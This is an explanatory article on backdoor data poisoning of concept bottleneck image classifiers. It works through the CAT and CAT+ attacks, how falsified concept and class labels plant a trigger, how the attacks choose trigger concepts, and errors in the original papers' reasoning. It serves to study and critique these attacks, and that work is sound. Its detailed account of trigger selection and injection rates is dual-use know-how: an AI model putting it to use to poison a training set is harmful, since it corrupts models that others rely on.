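# Targeted data poisoning of concept bottleneck image classifiers through altered concept labels

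## What is a concept bottleneck classifier, and what is data poisoning?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier, usually for images, that works in two steps. It first predicts a fixed list of human-readable attributes, called concepts, such as "black wing" or "hooked beak", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Data poisoning means altering part of a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A CBM needs training labels for its concepts as well as for its classes. The concept labels are often a table of ones and zeros with a row for each image, and someone who can edit a small share of the rows may be able to plant a pattern of concepts that makes the model predict a class they choose. *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two such attacks, CAT and CAT+, and most of the direct evidence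 comes from the same group.

### From image to concepts to class

Researchers used attributes to classify images of faces and animals in 2009, but end-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate than those systems. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the approach its present form. The method resizes one layer of any image network so that it has one unit per concept, and adds a training penalty that pulls each unit towards the label for its concept. In the resulting network, the concept predictor g maps an image x to a vector of concept scores, and the class predictor f maps that vector to a class, so the prediction is ŷ = f(g(x)).

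Suppose the photograph shows a Heermann gull, an example from *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025). A good g returns high scores for grey, black and an orange beak, and low scores for most other concepts. These scores are the only information about the photograph that f receives. In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, f is a single linear layer. For each species, it multiplies every concept score by a weight and adds up the products, and the species with the highest total is the prediction. With 112 concepts and 200 species, f has 22,400 weights, few enough for a patient person to read through. Nobody can read the concept predictor g in this way, because it is a large pretrained vision network.

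The design assumes that the concepts capture everything in the image that is relevant to the class. According to *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 papers on these models (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), when the list of concepts is too short, either accuracy falls or the concept scores carry extra information about the class. Researchers call the second outcome leakage.

### Three ways to train it

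Each training record has three parts: an image x, a vector of concept labels c and a class label y. Training therefore involves two kinds of error, a class loss $L_Y$ and, for each concept j, a concept loss $L_{C_j}$. Joint training minimises both at once, summing over all records i:

$$\hat f,\hat g=\arg\min_{f,g}\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\,y^{(i)}\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\,c_j^{(i)}\big)\Big]$$

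The number λ, which is greater than zero, sets how heavily a concept error counts relative to a class error. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer need not match the concepts. Koh and colleagues settled on λ = 0.01 for birds and λ = 1 for a set of knee x-rays, and Lai and colleagues used 0.5. Because the formula adds up the losses of all the concepts, their total weight is larger than λ suggests. At λ = 0.01, 112 concepts together carry about 1.1 times the weight of the class loss; at λ = 0.5, 116 concepts carry 58 times its weight. If the code of Lai and colleagues sums the losses as their formula does, the models they attacked were trained with far more weight on getting the concepts right than the original bird model was.

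In sequential training the developer trains g first, on the images and their concept labels, then freezes it and trains f on the concepts that g predicts. This is what joint training approaches as λ grows very large. Independent training also fits g to the concept labels, but fits f to the labelled concepts directly, without passing through g:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_f\sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}),\,y^{(i)}\big)$$

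Once the model is in use, f receives predicted concepts under all three regimes. Koh and colleagues measured the following errors on bird photographs held back for testing:

| Training | What f learns from | Class error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | labelled concepts | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | predicted concepts, g frozen | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | predicted concepts, g still changing | 19.9% | 3.1% |

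An ordinary network without concept labels had a class error of 17.5%, so the bottleneck reduces accuracy on this task, though not by much under joint training.

The column showing what f learns from is the one that matters for poisoning. If someone edits a record's concept labels but not its photograph, f trains directly on the edited values under independent training. Under sequential or joint training, f learns from g's outputs for the unchanged photograph, so the edits affect f only to the extent that g has learned to reproduce them from the pixels. Lai and colleagues train jointly and leave the images unchanged, so their edits can reach f only through g.

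### Correcting a concept by hand

The main appeal of a CBM is that a person can correct the concepts it predicts. In a test-time intervention, someone replaces a wrong concept and f computes the class again, with no retraining. In an example from Park and colleagues, changing "has stripe" from yes to no while keeping the number of legs the same can change the prediction from zebra to horse.

The gains can be large. Koh and colleagues predicted the severity of arthritis from knee x-rays on a four-level scale, using ten clinical concepts. Supplying the true values of just two concepts cut the typical error (the root mean square error) from above 0.4 to about 0.3 of a level. On birds, Park and colleagues report that correcting every concept raised accuracy from 74.3% to 99.8%. The bird result is so high largely because all photographs of a species share one list of concept labels in the standard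 set-up, so a fully corrected list more or less identifies the species. Koh and colleagues describe their own bird interventions as optimistic, partly for this reason.

The form of f's input will matter for how researchers test attacks. An independently trained f takes zeros and ones, but in the sequential and joint bird models f takes raw scores, which can be any real number, so "set this concept to 1" has no single meaning. For those models, Koh and colleagues set the score to the 95th percentile of its values over the training data for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent".

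People tend to trust the concept layer because they can inspect and correct it. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, attribute this trust to the labels, because humans supplied the meaning of every unit in the layer. *Birds look like cars* (2025) extends the argument to security and suggests that a planted behaviour could be much easier to discover in a CBM than in some other interpretable models, since an auditor can compare the named concepts with the image.

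Some of this trust is unwarranted even without an attacker, because a unit labelled "bone spur" may track something else. Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, found that many concept predictors in practical use cannot always tell distinct concepts apart. Sinha and Zhang describe a similar finding from *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), where maps of the pixels behind a concept score included irrelevant background as well as the relevant part of the image. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint x-ray model with λ as low as 0.01, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made its predictions slightly worse.

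### Who supplies the concept labels

Most of the poisoning experiments use two datasets whose labels come from different sources. The Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB) holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with about 60 for most species. Wah, Branson and colleagues (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*) used workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to label each photograph with 312 yes-or-no attributes. The attributes fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Wah and colleagues warn that attribute labels contain more error and subjective judgement than species labels. Koh and colleagues point out that each attribute label came from a single worker who was not a bird expert. Some workers called a belly "red" where others would have called it "rufous".

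Koh and colleagues cleaned this up by majority vote: if more than half of the crow photographs had black wings according to the workers, every crow got black wings. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112. Lai and colleagues skipped the vote, so two photographs of one species can have different labels, and kept the attributes that occur in at least 500 images. That gave them 116, with over 90% overlap. (They also credit Koh's procedure with 116 attributes; the original paper has 112.)

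Animals with Attributes (AwA) covers 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes, such as "furry" and "has claws". In the attack papers, "AwA" refers to the newer of its two versions, AwA2, which Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Zero-Shot Learning*. *Recent Advances in Zero-shot Recognition* (2017) reports 37,322 images in AwA2 and 30,475 in the original. Each animal class has a single vector of 85 values, according to *Bi-Semantic Reconstructing Generative Network for Zero-shot Learning* (2019), so every photograph of an animal has the same labels, whether or not its claws are visible. Lai and colleagues report no change to these attributes and split the images into 18,652 for training and 18,670 for testing.

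In medicine, experts supply the labels, but this is less safe than it sounds. For the 36,369 knee x-rays, two radiologists read the overall arthritis grade, which is the class label, and a third helped settle certain disagreements. Two readers also assessed the narrowing of the joint space. According to Koh and colleagues, a single reader supplied all the other clinical concepts, eight of the ten in the model.

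Expert labels are expensive, so developers increasingly get concept labels from a vision-language model, a network that relates images to text. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, describe two common methods. One uses a model such as CLIP to score how closely an image matches a written description of the concept. The other asks the model whether the concept is present and records the answer. A language model can also write the list of concepts. Debole and colleagues found that labels from vision-language models could differ considerably from expert labels, even when experts wrote the descriptions. They also found that a classifier could still predict the right class from poor concepts, so high accuracy on the final task is weak evidence that the concept labels are sound.

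Lai and colleagues write that an attacker could poison the data through crowd labelling or public sources such as medical checklists. They assume the attacker can read all the training data and alter a small fraction of it, but cannot control the training process or the architecture.

### The vocabulary of poisoning

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. In ordinary image backdoors, the trigger is often a patch of pixels. In attacks on concept labels, it is a set of concepts with fixed values, and the trigger size is the number of concepts in the set. The target class is the class the attacker wants the model to assign to inputs containing the trigger.

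Take a trigger of size two, "olive eyes = 1, striped wing = 1", with albatross as the target class. The attacker picks the record of a gull, leaves the photograph as it is, writes a 1 into those two places of the concept vector and changes the class label to albatross. In the notation of Lai and colleagues this is

$$(x,\;c,\;y)\;\rightarrow\;(x,\;c\oplus\tilde c,\;y_{tc})$$

where $\tilde c$ holds the trigger values, $y_{tc}$ is the target class, and ⊕ means "overwrite the trigger's places in c and keep the rest". Since the record came from another class and now has the target's label, this is a dirty-label attack. A clean-label attack alters only records that already belong to the target class.

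The injection rate is the share of training records that the attacker alters. Even a low rate can cover many records relative to the size of a class. Two per cent of the AwA training set is 373 records, about as many as an average class contains. CUB has 200 classes, so two per cent of its training set is roughly four classes' worth of records, and a dirty-label attack moves all of them into one class.

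Two numbers measure the result of an attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class when the trigger is present. Clean accuracy is the poisoned model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attacker wants it to stay close to an unpoisoned model's accuracy, since a drop would give the owner reason to investigate. Interpreting an ASR requires knowing how the trigger was introduced. In a concept-space test, the researcher inserts the trigger directly into the predicted concept vector, which a real attacker normally cannot do. An end-to-end test starts from an image.

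Backdoors are easy to confuse with random annotation errors and with poisoning aimed at a single test image. Random annotation errors, which Park and colleagues study, also corrupt concept labels, but they don't favour any particular class. In single-image poisoning, the attacker alters training data so that the classifier assigns the wrong class to one photograph chosen in advance. This attack uses no trigger, and succeeding on that photograph doesn't let the attacker redirect others.

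The third kind of attack perturbs the inputs to a trained model. In *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, Sridhar (2026) leaves the training data alone and makes small changes to an input's pixels, which shift the concepts a trained CBM predicts and therefore the class. This exploits a weakness the model already has, whereas a backdoor has to be planted. The two attacks can be combined. An attacker who controls only a photograph has to produce the backdoor's trigger concepts through its pixels. Measuring how much of the attack's success is due to the backdoor then requires a comparison with an unpoisoned model.

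## How can a few altered records steer a classifier to a chosen class?

The attack relies on a combination of concepts that rarely occurs in clean data. The attacker writes that combination into some records and gives them all the same class label. Most records with the combination then belong to that class, and a classifier trained on them can learn to treat the combination as a sign of the class. In theory, the attack needs very few altered records. In a trained CBM, its success also depends on whether the combination ever reaches the class predictor f, which the published experiments do not measure directly.

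### What the attacker changes and needs to know

The attack turns a record $(x, c, y)$ into $(x, c\oplus\tilde c, y_{tc})$, with the image unchanged. If e is the set of trigger concepts, the new label for each concept i is

$$(c\oplus\tilde c)_i=\begin{cases}\tilde c_i & \text{if } i\in e\\ c_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Lai and colleagues randomly pick records from outside the target class and replace them with altered versions, so the training set stays the same size.

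CAT and CAT+ change the class label as well as the concept labels, which the phrase "concept-level attack" makes easy to overlook. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that change labels, inputs or both, and CAT and CAT+ belong with the label attacks. If the attacker wrote the trigger into gull records and left the class as "gull", the model would learn to associate the trigger with gulls. The need to change the class label makes crowd labelling, which Lai and colleagues suggest, a less plausible route for the attack, since a worker hired only to tick attributes doesn't control that label.

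Lai and colleagues assume the attacker has all the training data, but CAT and CAT+ choose the trigger using only the concept labels and class labels, not the images or the victim's model. Choosing a 20-concept trigger on the bird data took under 2 seconds on average with CAT and about 29 seconds with CAT+.

The attacker needs to edit individual records. Someone who could edit only AwA's shared list of concepts for an animal would change the concept labels for all photographs of that animal at once, which is a different attack from the one Lai and colleagues tested.

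An attacker might also be able to change only the class labels. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) describes such an attack on CLIP, in which the attacker chooses a concept as the trigger and relabels images that naturally contain it. In a CBM, this would leave the concept labels used to train the concept predictor g unchanged. But the attacker would need enough images that contain the trigger, and a trigger that common would also appear in ordinary inputs and cause noticeable mistakes.

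*Birds look like cars* suggests that when a vision-language model supplies the concept labels, the attacker could try to mislead that model. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) offers limited evidence on this. A multimodal language model labelled bird images with the help of reference examples, and the researchers contaminated 20% of those examples with a conflicting concept. The model wrongly marked the intended concept as present in 23.2% of the poisoned negative examples, compared with 19.8% of the ordinary ones. The researchers conclude that the model follows the written description of the concept more than the examples. However, they were testing for accidental associations, and an attacker who could rewrite the description might do better.

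### Why rare combinations need so few records

An example dataset has 1,000 records, with 100 in each of 10 classes. Each concept is present in 10% of records, independently of the class and of the other concepts. The attacker picks 20 records that are outside the target class and lack the trigger, sets their trigger concepts to 1 and changes their class labels to the target class.

With a one-concept trigger, 100 clean records already contain the concept, and 10 of them are in the target class. Poisoning adds 20 to both numbers, so the target class now accounts for 30 of 120 records, or 0.25. A given pair of concepts occurs in only 10 clean records, and a given triple in only one on average. The same 20 altered records therefore make up most of the cases:

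| Trigger size | Clean records with the trigger (in target class) | After poisoning (in target class) | Chance of target class given trigger | Altered records needed for a chance of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 (10) | 120 (30) | 0.25 | 800 |
| 2 | 10 (1) | 30 (21) | 0.70 | 80 |
| 3 | 1 (0.1) | 21 (20.1) | 0.96 | 8 |

In general, with a trigger of k concepts and m altered records, the chance is

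$$P(\text{target}\mid\text{trigger})=\frac{100\times 0.1^{k}+m}{1000\times 0.1^{k}+m}$$

Each extra concept in the trigger makes it ten times rarer in clean data, so the attacker needs a tenth as many records for the same effect. Among records without the trigger, poisoning raises the target class's share only from 10% to 10.2%, whatever the trigger size, which is why a backdoor can leave clean accuracy almost unchanged.

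In the example, the other concepts carry no information about the class, but in a real dataset a gull's other concepts point strongly towards "gull". The trigger has to outweigh them, so the odds of the target class matter more than its probability. After poisoning, a record with the one-concept trigger is 3 times as likely to be in the target class as in any particular other class. This ratio rises to 21 for two concepts and about 200 for three. The altered records also train the model to choose the target class when the evidence conflicts, because their remaining concepts still describe a gull while their class label is albatross.

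Real concepts are not independent, and this can help or hurt the attacker. A bird with a red belly often has a red breast. If two concepts always occur together, the pair is as common as either concept alone, and the chance falls from 0.70 back to 0.25. A pair of different beak shapes on one bird would be much rarer, but it would also look odder to anyone reading the record.

The example also shows the error in a bound that Lai and colleagues give for their attack. Under this bound, the loss of accuracy caused by the trigger is at most the injection rate p times the average loss for a single triggered input. At an injection rate of 10%, the loss could therefore not exceed 10 percentage points. But their strongest result on birds is a 93.01% attack success rate, which leaves at most 7% of the birds from other classes correctly classified. The model's clean accuracy is 75.53%, so the loss is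 at least about 68 points. The derivation uses the share of altered training records where it should use the share of test inputs that contain the trigger. In this test every input contains it, so the correct share is 1, and the bound then only repeats the definition of the average loss.

The original version of *CAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had a worse error in its formal statement of the attack. It required the prediction to be the same with and without the trigger, which would rule out a successful attack. The 2026 version corrects this. Neither error affects the measured results, since CAT and CAT+ choose their triggers by other rules.

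### Where the counting argument fails

A trigger can be rare in clean records and still fail. If an attacker picks 20 of the 116 bird concepts at random and sets them all to 1, hardly any clean record will match, so the chance of the target class given the trigger should be close to 1. But when Lai and colleagues tried random selection as a baseline, with 20 concepts and 10% of the records altered, the attack success rate was 5.78%.

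Small triggers also succeed less often than one would expect from counting records. Ten per cent of the standard bird training set is about 600 records. Even if a pair of concepts occurred in one clean record in ten, those 600 altered records would make the target class about half of all records with the pair, far more than any other species. Yet with two-concept triggers at this 10% poisoning rate, CAT succeeded on 7.55% of inputs and CAT+ on 26.65%.

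Part of the reason is that f learns a smooth function of the concept scores rather than a separate output for each combination. If f is a single linear layer, it adds up a weight for each concept, so a two-concept trigger needs two large weights to outweigh all the evidence for "gull". Those large weights would cause errors on clean birds that have one of the two concepts. With 20 trigger concepts, each weight can be small. The models that Lai and colleagues attacked have a hidden layer of 512 units in f, so they can represent combinations more flexibly, but the functions they learn are still smooth.

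This explains the weakness of small triggers better than the failure of the random 20-concept trigger, which had plenty of concepts to spread the weight over. The count also depends on f learning from the altered labels, which it didn't do in these experiments.

### What reaches the class predictor during training

Under independent training, each altered record gives f the exact trigger the attacker wrote, paired with the target class. The counting argument applies almost directly, subject to what f can represent. The attack can still fail because of the mismatch between training and use that *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes. Even if f has learned the trigger perfectly, it will never receive the trigger in use unless g can produce it from an image.

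Under sequential and joint training, the trigger can affect f only through g's output, so g must first learn to predict olive eyes and a striped wing for a gull that has neither. Lai and colleagues do not report what their jointly trained g outputs for the altered photographs, so the next steps are untested reasoning.

The altered gull photographs look no different from the others, because the attacker chose the records at random and left the pixels alone. So g can reproduce the trigger for those photographs only by memorising them individually. Zhao and colleagues describe deep networks as able to memorise poisoned samples without losing much performance on benign ones. The random crops, flips and colour changes that Lai and colleagues apply during training make memorisation harder but don't rule it out. If g memorises the photographs, f receives the trigger together with the target class,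 while new gull photographs still produce ordinary gull concepts, as the attacker intended.

If g doesn't memorise the altered records, its best prediction for each trigger concept is the share of similar photographs labelled 1 for that concept. At a 10% injection rate, about one gull in ten has the planted labels, so g would give each trigger concept a probability near 0.1 for every gull, altered or not. The full trigger would never appear in f's training data. Instead, f would receive much the same concept predictions for altered records as for normal gulls, but with the wrong class label. Since nine gulls in ten still have the right class label, f would keep predicting "gull", and the attacker would have added noise without planting a backdoor.

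Joint training is more complicated because the class loss also changes g, which encourages the layers before the concept layer to learn the class. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* points out that independent and sequential training do not encourage this. On an altered gull, the class loss pushes g towards any scores that make f predict "albatross", and these need not include the trigger. The concept loss pushes g towards the trigger itself, and it probably has far more weight at the settings of Lai and colleagues.

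The closest experimental evidence comes from Park and colleagues, who trained bird models under all three regimes after flipping labels at random:

| Training | Class accuracy, 10% noise | Class accuracy, 30% noise | Concept accuracy, 10% noise | Concept accuracy, 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 57.7% | 23.3% | 93.8% | 89.1% |
| Sequential | 66.6% | 47.0% | 93.8% | 89.1% |
| Joint | 75.2% | 59.8% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

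Independent and sequential training produce the same concept predictor g, so these two rows differ only in whether f learned from labelled or predicted concepts. On clean labels the two regimes perform about equally well, as Koh and colleagues found. At 30% noise, f was right half as often when it learned from labelled concepts as when it learned from predicted ones. Evidently g filtered out many of the false labels before they reached f. It should also filter a trigger written into a random tenth of the photographs.

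The joint row is less clear. Its concept accuracy is close to 90% at 10% noise and 70% at 30% noise, roughly what a predictor would score if it had learned the flipped labels. That would help an attacker, because it would mean that g learns false labels more easily under joint training. But the scores would also look like this if the test labels contained the same flips. In either case, random flips differ from a trigger, which repeats the same values in every altered record.

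Park and colleagues also found that wrong class labels alone did little harm, while wrong concept labels alone did nearly as much harm as both together. They attribute this partly to their linear f, which has too little capacity to fit false class labels. This gives limited reassurance about the attack, because its false class labels all name one species. In the standard bird training set, a 10% injection rate leaves the target class with about 630 records and every other species with about 27.

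If g had memorised the altered photographs, f would have received the random trigger about 600 times, always with the target class, and should have learned it. The trigger's success rate of only 5.78% suggests that g mostly didn't memorise them. It also suggests that enlarging the target class isn't enough on its own, because the random baseline enlarged it by just as much.

CAT+ may have reached 93.01% with the same number of records and concepts because g learns some false labels much more easily than others. Or CAT+ may pick concepts that already point to the target class, so that writing 20 of them into the concept vector would push even an unpoisoned model towards that class. Testing an unpoisoned model with the same trigger would help to separate the two explanations, but Lai and colleagues report no attack success rate for one. *Guarding the Gate* (2024), a defence paper from the same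 group, states the goal as making the poisoned model predict the target class when "presented with concept vectors that contain the trigger", but a model could do that without having learned anything from the altered photographs. Other researchers could check with the attack code, but the project page of Lai and colleagues listed it as "coming soon" while the paper was under review.

### Altering only the target class

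A clean-label attacker falsifies concept labels but leaves the class labels correct, so access to the concept labels is enough. Lai and colleagues define this variant but report no results for it, and both versions of their paper concentrate on the dirty-label attack.

The two variants are equally strong if we consider only the record counts. Adding a three-concept trigger to 20 of the 100 target records in the worked example again gives 20.1 target records out of 21, or 0.96. But an altered albatross record still has all its normal albatross concepts, and f can predict the class correctly from those, so training on it does little to increase the trigger's weight. No altered record combines the trigger and the albatross label with another class's concepts, so f gets no examples in which the trigger outweighs evidence for another class. This variant therefore seems likely to have a lower success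 rate, though nobody appears to have measured it on a CBM.

The size of the target class also limits the clean-label variant. The standard bird training set has 5,994 photographs of 200 species, about 30 for each, so a clean-label attacker can alter at most 0.5% of the records. Lai and colleagues report no injection rate below 1% for birds, which is twice that limit. Their lowest rate for AwA, 2%, equals an entire average class. Their success rates therefore don't show how well a clean-label attack would work.

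The variant could work better in one respect, because the altered photographs all show the same species, so g can learn the false labels from the bird's appearance without memorising anything. If the attacker altered all 30 albatross records, g would learn to predict the trigger for any albatross, and f would learn to associate the trigger with that class, even under sequential or joint training. How far the trigger would then move a gull's classification towards "albatross" is an open question.

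Koh and colleagues cleaned the bird data by taking a majority vote within each species. If this vote came after the poisoning, a clean-label attacker would have to alter only 16 of the target class's 30 records, because the vote would copy the trigger to the other 14. The vote also wouldn't stop the dirty-label attack at the rates tested so far. At 2%, about 120 altered records would join the 30 real ones in the target class and outvote them. The trigger would spread to every record in the class, but the real photographs would lose much of their own description, because most of the votes would come from other species. With fewer than about 30 altered records, the real ones would be the majority, and the vote would remove any trigger value that their species doesn't already have, leaving only the false class labels.

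## How do the CAT and CAT+ attacks choose which concepts to alter?

CAT and CAT+ differ only in how they choose the trigger. CAT chooses concepts that reveal little about the target class and gives them all the same value. CAT+ scores each pairing of a concept and a value by how strongly it indicates the target class, then selects the highest-scoring pairs. Both attacks then write the trigger into random records from other classes and change those records' class labels, and the victim trains on the result. The published description of CAT+ does not fully specify its central step, and the two most plausible ways to complete it lead to very different triggers.

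### How CAT finds its concepts

Lai and colleagues choose the CAT trigger in four steps:

1. Take every training record of the target class and add an equal number of random records from other classes.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from the concept labels whether a record belongs to the target class. This gives each concept a coefficient, which is positive if the concept counts towards the target class and negative if it counts against it.
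3. Rank the concepts by the absolute size of their coefficients and keep the smallest, up to the trigger size.
4. Check whether most concept labels in the dataset are 0 or 1. If most are 0, set every trigger concept to 1, and if most are 1, set every trigger concept to 0.

The first step matters because a single bird species makes up only 0.5% of the training set. Without balancing, a regression could be 99.5% accurate by always predicting "not the target".

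The last step follows from the counting argument, since a row of uncommon values rarely occurs in clean data. Most bird labels are 0, because a belly has only one or two of the 15 listed colours, so the bird trigger is a row of ones. But CAT uses the same value for every concept in the trigger, based on the whole dataset. If 80% of birds have some concept, setting it to 1 adds almost nothing to the trigger's rarity. An attacker could instead choose the less common value of each concept separately, with little extra effort.

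### Why choose concepts that hardly matter?

Lai and colleagues argue that this choice makes the changes harder to detect, because a model tends to give such concepts low weights, so altering them has little effect on its behaviour. But an annotator reading a gull's record sees the labels, not the weights, and might find twenty false labels odd even if none of them matters for recognising an albatross.

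Altering concepts that have low weights in a model trained on clean data can still change predictions, because the poisoned model learns new weights. If the class predictor f learns to associate an uninformative concept with albatrosses, it loses little of the information it needs to classify other birds. Changing the weight of a highly informative concept would cause more mistakes on clean photographs.

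If the concepts CAT chooses reveal little about the target class, writing them into a gull's concept vector shouldn't push an unpoisoned model towards that class. Any success the attack has is then more likely to come from the altered records.

Lai and colleagues also state that the filter ensures the chosen concepts have relatively low relevance to the other classes. The regression cannot ensure this, because it only compares the target class with a mixture of the other classes. A concept could perfectly separate two species of gull and still get a coefficient near zero when the target is an albatross. In the bird data, the mixture has only about 30 records, so it covers at most about 30 of the 199 other species.

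### Too few records for the regression

On the bird data, the regression estimates 116 coefficients from about 60 records, so many sets of coefficients usually fit perfectly. The set the software returns depends on which records from other classes happened to be drawn and on the software's settings, especially any penalty on large coefficients. Lai and colleagues do not give these settings. Two attackers with the same data could therefore get different triggers.

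AwA has more records, about 746 for an average target class, but all photographs of the same animal class share the same concept labels. The regression therefore has at most 50 distinct concept vectors from which to estimate 85 coefficients.

A small coefficient can also be misleading when concepts overlap. If birds with a red belly nearly always have a red breast, the regression may give most of the weight to one concept. The other then looks irrelevant, although it is almost as informative.

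The filter may also favour rare concepts, which would help explain why CAT works better than random selection. A concept that has the same label in all 60 records can't help the regression, so with a standard penalty its coefficient is exactly zero, and CAT will choose it. The rarest concepts that Lai and colleagues kept occur in about 4% of the bird photographs. A concept this rare has about a 27% chance of being absent from all 30 random records. If albatrosses lack it too, CAT puts it at the top of its list.

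Rare concepts make good triggers because the planted labels can outnumber the real ones. Suppose the attacker alters 600 bird records, about 10% of the training set. If 250 clean records have a given concept, about 73% of the records with that concept will be in the target class after poisoning. If 1,800 clean records have it, the figure is about 27%. Provided the altered labels reach f during training, the rare concept should be much more useful to a smooth f, which adds up evidence from separate concepts.

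The result for another selection rule that Lai and colleagues tested fits this explanation. The rule chose the concepts whose labels varied most across the training set. For labels of 0 and 1, these are the concepts present in closest to half of the records, so the rule avoids rare concepts. It did only slightly better than random selection. A different rule, which chose the concepts with the largest gradients for the target class loss, did much better, so rarity is not the only factor. That rule needs a trained model to compute the gradients, whereas CAT and CAT+ need only the labels.

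### How CAT+ scores a concept

CAT+ builds its trigger one concept at a time. In each round it considers every pair of a concept and a value, such as "striped wing = 1" or "striped wing = 0", and adds the pair with the highest score. It stops when the trigger has reached the required size. The score is

$$Z=\frac{p-p_0}{p_0(1-p_0)/p}=\frac{p\,(p-p_0)}{p_0(1-p_0)}$$

Here $p_0$ is the target class's share of all training records, and p is its share after the search has applied the value to the concept. For a bird species, $p_0$ is 0.005. If p is 0.02, Z is 0.015 × 0.02 / 0.004975, or about 0.06. If p is 0.05, Z is about 0.45. So Z grows much faster than p. In this example, Z becomes 7.5 times as large when p becomes 2.5 times as large.

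This faster growth does not affect the choice of concepts. $p_0$ stays the same throughout the search, and Z is positive only when p is above $p_0$. In that range, a higher p always means a higher Z. CAT+ would choose the same trigger if it ranked the pairs by p alone.

Lai and colleagues call Z a "Z-score", but it isn't one in the usual sense. A normal z-score depends on how many records support the estimate. An earlier attack on text classifiers, which Yan, Gupta and Ren (2022) described in *BITE*, uses the standard version to choose trigger words:

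$$z=\frac{p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where n is the number of records that contain the word. The formula for CAT+ has no square root, and it has p where the standard formula has n. The search in CAT+ closely resembles the one in *BITE*, although Lai and colleagues do not cite that paper.

The table compares the measures for a training set of 6,000 records, 30 of them in the target class. It also gives the information gain, which Lai and colleagues use to justify Z.

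| Records with the value | Of these, in the target class | p | Z in CAT+ | Standard z-score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 3.7 | 0.0010 |
| 1,500 | 30 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 8.2 | 0.0101 |
| 300 | 9 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 6.1 | 0.0024 |
| 300 | 15 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 11.1 | 0.0061 |

The first two rows have the same Z, although one value occurs in a fifth of the target class and the other in all of it. The third row has a higher Z than the second but a lower standard z-score. In a small dataset, a value that occurs in only a few records could get a very high Z by chance. This is somewhat less likely in the bird data, because Lai and colleagues kept only attributes that occur in at least 500 photographs.

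### Does the score track information gain?

Information gain measures how much knowing a concept reduces uncertainty about the class, on average over all records. Lai and colleagues define it as

$$I=H(y)-H(y\mid c)$$

where H(y) is the uncertainty about whether a record belongs to the target class and H(y | c) is the uncertainty that remains once the concept is known. They then divide by H(y), which doesn't change the ranking. They state that Z is a monotonic function of the resulting ratio, so that a higher Z always means a higher information gain, but they don't prove it.

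The table shows that this is not always true. The first two rows have the same Z, but the information gain in the second is ten times as large. The last row has more than seven times the Z of the second row but a lower information gain. The second value is so informative because every target record has it, which means a record without it cannot be in the target class. Z does not measure the information gained from a value's absence.

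The claim does hold when two values occur in equally many records and both have p above $p_0$. The one with the higher Z then also has the higher information gain. But real concepts differ widely in how common they are, so this doesn't justify substituting Z for information gain across all of them.

CAT+ can still be an effective attack despite the error, because a trigger can work well without maximising information gain. An attacker cares about what f predicts when the trigger is present, and Z is at least aimed at that. But Lai and colleagues' theory doesn't show that CAT+ finds the best concepts. It also doesn't support their description of CAT+ as optimising stealth, since nothing in Z penalises a conspicuous choice. By contrast, the search in *BITE* considers only changes that a language model rates as plausible, and limits how many each sentence can receive.

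### The missing step in the search

In the pseudocode for CAT+, the search applies a value to a concept "in D", the training set, and then computes p. Taken literally, this means writing the same value, such as a 1 for "striped wing", into every record. The target class's share of the records with that value is then its share of the whole training set, so p equals $p_0$ and Z is zero for every pair. Because the search only accepts a pair with a score above zero, it would never choose one, and its loop would never end. The information gain would also be zero, because a concept with the same value in every record provides no information about the class.

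The experiments did produce triggers, so the program must do something else. It might count the records that already have the value. In that case, p is the share of striped-wing records in the clean data that belong to the target class. This fits Lai and colleagues' statement that a higher Z indicates a stronger correlation with the target label.

Alternatively, the search might apply the value only to records in the target class, as in *BITE*. Yan and colleagues study clean-label attacks, so they alter only sentences that already have the target label. In CAT+, the search would give all 30 albatross records striped wings before computing p. If 270 other birds had striped wings, p would be 30 out of 300, or 0.1. This reading fits the statement that Z measures the change in the target class's probability after poisoning, but it would be an odd way to simulate a dirty-label attack, which alters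 records from other classes.

If zebra is the target class, counting existing records favours traits that zebras have and few other animals share, such as stripes. Altering the zebra records favours traits that few other animals have, whether or not zebras have them, so flippers would do as well as stripes if they were equally rare among other animals. The second method would also choose almost the same trigger for every target class, because the traits that are rare among non-zebras are mostly the same as those rare among non-horses.

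A third possibility is that p is the target class's share of the records that match the whole trigger so far. Each choice would then depend on the earlier ones, as expected of an iterative method. But after a few concepts, probably only target records would match. From then on p would be 1, its maximum, and many candidates would tie. Most of a 20-concept trigger could then depend on the order of the concepts in the list.

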